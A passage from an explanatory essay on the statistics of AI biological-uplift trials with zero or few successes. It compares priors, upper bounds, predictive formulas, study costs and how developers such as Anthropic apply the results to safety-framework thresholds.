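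Linked priors also prevent the strange conclusion that zero successes in both arms are strong evidence of equal success rates. In *A Puzzle of Proportions*, Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) compared the hypothesis that two rates are equal with the hypothesis that they differ, using the Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than the other. With no events among 100 people in each group, independent uniform priors gave a Bayes factor of 50.75 in favour of equal rates. A linked prior, placed on the average log odds and the log odds ratio, gave only 1.40.

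The same calculation for 20 people per arm gives a Bayes factor of 10.8 under independent uniform priors. By a common rule of thumb, that is strong evidence that AI makes no difference, even though nobody in the study completed the task. The factor is this high because independent uniform priors put much of their weight on large differences between the arms, which would make two counts of zero unlikely. Such a study is good evidence against a large absolute effect, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI multiplies a tiny success rate.

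Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds prior as the new default. They attribute the difference between the Bayes factors to the log-odds scale rather than to the link between the groups, and report that the posterior distributions lead to very similar conclusions. But an uplift study should not adopt their default settings unchanged, because their prior for the average log odds is centred on a rate of 50% and puts 95% probability on rates between 12% and 88%, which leaves little for a rate of 5%. Howard's prior is not centred on 50% in this way, but it gives a usable posterior only if there is at least one success in either arm.

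Linking the arms assumes part of the answer. With *σ* = 1, the prior gives almost no probability to a rise from 2% to 50%, yet a developer may be running the study because it fears that a new model could have that effect. Setting *σ* to 2 raises the upper end of the range from 13% to 51%. Independent priors also make an assumption, arguably a less plausible one. A study with few successes should therefore report its results under at least two values of *σ* chosen in advance.

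Log odds are also hard to discuss with biologists or security experts. *Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) makes this criticism and instead puts beta priors on three probabilities. For an uplift study, these would be the chance of success without AI, the chance that AI rescues someone who would otherwise fail, and the chance that it misleads someone who would otherwise succeed. If an expert puts them at 5%, 5% and 10%, the implied success rate with AI is

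0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%.

The arms are linked because both success rates depend on the first probability. An expert who has watched novices work with a model can also estimate the other two probabilities from experience, for example by recalling how often the model's advice solved a problem and how often it ruined a sample.

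## What an upper bound can support in a risk decision

A developer may have to decide whether to release a model when almost no study participants have succeeded. The developer can compare a cautious upper bound on the success rate with a limit set beforehand, or use the whole posterior to calculate the risk of each choice. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions from the same 20 failures.

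### The regulator's case for a bound

Drug regulators have used upper bounds this way for decades. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed between European, Japanese and American regulators, covers drugs taken for months or years for non-life-threatening conditions. It treats 100 patients followed for at least a year as acceptable. If none of them has a serious adverse event, there is reasonable assurance, according to the guideline, that the one-year incidence is "no greater than 3%", which is the bound the rule of three gives. The regulators don't expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

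A fixed bound is practical for a regulator because a company can't lower it by choosing a convenient prior and knows before the trial how many patients it needs. A company with little data gets a high bound, so the burden of proof stays with the applicant. Background knowledge changes the size of the study instead of the estimate. For example, ICH asks for more patients or longer follow-up when animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm. An AI regulator could similarly demand more participants for a model that scores well on virology tests.

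Regulators also accept posterior probabilities. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers Bayesian methods for a trial's main analysis. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the draft lets companies define success by a posterior probability, but the FDA expects them to justify the prior and check in advance how the rule would perform.

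In a small uplift study, the choice of prior can change the decision. Suppose a developer may release a model if the posterior probability of a success rate above 10% is less than 5%. When none of 20 participants succeed, that probability is 3.9% under the Jeffreys prior and 10.9% under the uniform prior, so the model passes only under the Jeffreys prior. If the true rate were exactly 10%, 12% of such studies would have no successes, and a developer using the Jeffreys prior could release the model after any of them.

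### Cautious inputs can give incautious answers

An upper bound is cautious about the quantity it bounds, but not necessarily about other quantities calculated from it. In the newborn screening case from *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using a high figure for the false-positive rate made the baby's chance of having the disorder look about a third of what it should have been. Using the observed rate of zero would have made the disorder look certain. Winkler, Smith and Fryback conclude that analysts should report the whole distribution and choose a summary that suits the question. The posterior mean is the right figure for interpreting one baby's test result, but predicting the number of false positives in a future group requires the full distribution.

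The same thing can happen with the comparison arm of an uplift study. Suppose none of 20 people succeed without AI and two of 20 succeed with it. To be cautious about what novices can do unaided, a planner might use the exact upper limit of 13.9% as the rate without AI. The planner would then miss the apparent uplift and conclude that AI lowers the success rate, from 13.9% to 10%. Under uniform priors, the posterior means are 4.5% without AI and 13.6% with it.

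A regulator can reasonably compare an upper bound with a fixed limit, such as ICH's 3%, because there is no further calculation for the bound to distort. But it can distort the results of a larger risk model if somebody copies it into one, which is likely when the bound is the only number a study reports.

### Pessimism compounds when bounds are combined

Risk models often multiply several probabilities. Quigley, Revie and Dawson warn in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that combining upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5% level of each bound suggests.

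Suppose 20 people attempt one stage of a task, another 20 attempt a second stage, and everyone fails. The exact 95% upper limit on each stage's pass rate is 13.9%, and multiplying the two limits gives 1.9%. With independent uniform priors for the two pass rates, the 95% credible bound on their product is only about 0.8%. The probability that the product exceeds 1.9% is about 0.6%, so multiplying two 95% limits gives something closer to a 99% limit. The result becomes more conservative with each added stage. This may, by coincidence, partly offset the opposite error that arises when the same skilled people tend to pass both stages.

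Quigley and colleagues, who write for hospitals, propose a single best estimate instead. With *x* events in *n* trials, they estimate the risk as

2/(5*n*) if *x* = 0, and *x*/*n* if *x* is 1 or more.

The first line approximates an estimate that minimises the largest expected error. When none of 20 participants succeed, it gives 2%, slightly below the Jeffreys posterior mean of 2.4%.

The paper illustrates its formula with two examples. In the first, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 sepsis cases involved an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures then sees none in 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, while the paper's formula gives 0.8%. In the second, a hospital that had two serious complications in about 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%, adds an X-ray check and sees none in the next 125. The rule of three gives 2.4%, and the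 formula gives 0.32%. The paper takes the formula's estimates as signs that the new procedure reduced the risk in each case.

The data are too weak to show that either change made a difference. If neither had, the hospitals would still have seen no events about 60% of the time. The formula gives a reasonable single figure for a longer calculation, but a developer who used it to argue that a safeguard had worked would often be attributing a chance result to the safeguard.

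### Predicting the next 20 attempts

A decision-maker may care less about the success rate than about whether anyone will succeed. If *n* people have all failed and *m* more people from the same population attempt the task under the same conditions, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives

P(at least one success) = 1 − B(*a*, *b* + *n* + *m*)/B(*a*, *b* + *n*),

where B is the beta function. This is the zero-success case of the beta-binomial prediction formula in Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics*. For the uniform prior it simplifies to

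*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1),

and for the Jeffreys prior it is very close to

1 − √((*n* + 0.25)/(*n* + *m* + 0.25)).

After 20 failures, the chance that at least one of 20 new people succeeds is therefore 20/41, or 49%, under the uniform prior and 29% under the Jeffreys prior. Treating the exact upper limit as the true rate gives

1 − (1 − 0.139)^20 = 95%.

The upper limit is defined as the success rate at which a group of 20 has only a 5% chance of having no successes. It would be absurd to use that rate as a forecast and conclude from zero successes in this group that someone in the next will almost certainly succeed.

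| Method, after none of 20 succeed | 1 new person | 5 new people | 20 new people | 100 new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact upper limit used as the rate | 13.9% | 53% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Uniform prior | 4.5% | 19% | 49% | 83% |
| Jeffreys prior | 2.4% | 10% | 29% | 59% |
| Quigley and colleagues' 2% used as the rate | 2.0% | 10% | 33% | 87% |

The last row shows why one number is not enough. The 2% estimate gives the lowest chance of success for one new person, but a higher chance than either posterior that at least one of 100 new people succeeds. Treating the rate as known to be 2% ignores the possibility that it is far lower, in which case all 100 might fail.

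The same method can limit the number of successes expected in a second study of the same size, for which Tuyl and colleagues suggested a rule of four instead of three. They argue that this limit should come from the posterior predictive distribution, which gives a probability to each possible future count. With 100 people in each study and no successes in the first, the uniform prior puts a 94.1% probability on three or fewer successes in the second, just short of 95%, so the limit is four. The Jeffreys prior puts 95.1% on two or fewer, so its limit is two. The limit on a future count therefore depends on the prior, just as the bound on the rate does.

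### What a low bound costs

To get an exact 95% upper limit below *L* without a single success, a study needs more than

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *L*)

participants in the AI arm. Any success raises the number.

| Target upper limit | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A study of the minimum size also meets the 5% limit only if all 59 participants fail. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of that is only 55%, so a model well within the limit would miss the target in nearly half of such studies. A developer who wants a fair chance of clearing a safe model needs a study large enough to meet the limit even if one or two participants succeed.

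Real trials are often much smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial only for Anthropic. Meta had also run its cyber study of Llama 3. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. If everyone in a group that size had failed a pass-or-fail test, the exact upper limit on the success rate would have been between 26% and 31%.

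Even the Active Site trial, with 77 people in its AI arm, was too small to bring the upper limit below 1%. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. At that average, an AI arm of 299 people would alone cost $3.7 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most of the costs are fixed.

METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Time is also short, since companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and four frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests companies use for each release. This would work only if a company could tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to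 download can't take them back if a later trial reveals a problem.

### What the 95% does not cover

Adding participants reduces sampling uncertainty, but it doesn't make a study more like the situation people worry about. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", meaning what the most capable models could do in the wrong hands. Several features of the trial could have made success less likely than it would be for a determined person. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and the researchers suggest that future trials may need to run longer than eight weeks.

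Participants may also have got less out of the models than a practised user would. Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In the computer-based tasks of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often did better than novices using them. But using AI more may not be enough. In the Active Site trial, neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture.

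Other features of the trial made success easier. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and its cloning task was simpler than real cloning work. METR says it is not yet clear whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

Newer models are a more predictable problem, because they usually make the old result too low. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argues that when the uniform-prior estimate is used for forecasting, it tends to overestimate the chance of something that has never happened, because it starts at 50%. It also assumes a constant chance even when technology is improving. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

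To adjust the limit for a newer model, a decision-maker has to assume how much that model changes the odds of success. If it doubled the odds, the Active Site limit of 11.5% would become 20.6%. The 95% confidence covers chance variation among participants in 2025, but not error in the assumed increase.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think that even large novice trials measure the wrong population. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a dangerous model should help them before it helps beginners. If so, a low upper bound for novices could reassure people after the risk from partly trained users has already grown. Past attackers also had training; for example, people with graduate degrees led the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme.

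One reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million people would contain about 300 of them, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would include an average of 0.2. Novices would then produce more successes than experts if their success rate was above 1 in 1,500, even if every expert succeeded. When all 20 or even 77 novices in a study fail, the rate could still be above or below that figure. This comparison also leaves out the harm from each success, which might be greater for an expert.

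A better defence of the Active Site trial is that it answered the question it was designed to answer. METR agrees that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do, and wants pilot studies with experts to begin now. These will be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define. Testing each expert both with and without AI, in random order, would account for differences in experience. But only experts who succeed in one condition and fail in the other would provide information about uplift. If the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails both times, the study will have the same shortage of information as a novice trial.

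### How forecasters used the result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the results of the Active Site trial and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

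These changes were small for a result that had surprised most of them, but they were reasonable. A novice's success in a supplied laboratory is only one of the things an attacker would need, and the outbreak question also covered accidents at professional laboratories.

The forecasters also said how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold difference, their median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

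These answers give a rough idea of how much the choice between a bound and a posterior matters. For the AI arm's four successes among 77 people, the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 6.3% and the exact upper limit is 11.5%. Linear interpolation between the forecasters' answers for 5% and 25% gives an outbreak risk of about 0.33% at the mean and 0.43% at the limit. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so disagreement about everything outside the laboratory matters far more here than the statistical method.

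### Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers use safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger protections, and Anthropic's published decisions show how uplift results inform that choice. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports the weapons-acquisition trial alongside expert testing and automated tests. Opus 4's stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's finding that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", though Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous.

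The company acted because it could not exclude a high risk, which is the kind of reasoning an upper bound supports. According to *Claude 4*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic set a numerical limit on the uplift it would consider acceptable in the trial. But the trial graded written plans against a detailed rubric, so the limit applied to uplift in those grades, not to the share of people who would succeed.

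Anthropic asked four staff whether Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior researcher. One condition for ruling this out was that fewer than half agreed. None did, and the card describes the result as well below the threshold. The result met the condition as written, but if the four were a random sample of researchers, the exact upper limit on the share who agree would be 53%. A later decision about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had said no, the upper limit would be 17%. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold at the time of Opus 4. Anthropic gave an overall judgment for Claude Opus 4.5, writing that the model did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities".

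In 2026 the main biological question moved from known weapons (CB-1 in Anthropic's terms) to novel ones (CB-2). *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an uplift trial in which no participant produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credibly executable. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. How much this zero supports that judgment depends on the number of plans. The exact upper limit on the success rate would be 26% with ten independent plans and 9.5% with 30. *RSP Evaluations*, from the same set of notes, also reports that protocols in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures each, and that more than 12 experts gave a median uplift rating of two out of four. It reports that Anthropic concluded catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible" with its protections in place.

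In July, Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The reviewers note that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also object that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of this risk.

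None of these verdicts is an upper bound on a success rate, and the threshold's current wording would make such a bound hard to apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A trial can measure help as the difference in success rates between two arms. To measure substitution, it would need to compare AI users against experts, and Anthropic would have to say how close the two groups' success rates must be.

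However, Anthropic does not wait for a model to cross a threshold before acting. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company introduced protections against both known and novel weapons for Mythos 5, although it had judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The article proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on whether AI removes particular bottlenecks. Small trials are better suited to testing this, because 20 participants per arm can be enough to show clearly that a bottleneck stops most people without AI but few people with it, even if nobody finishes the whole task.
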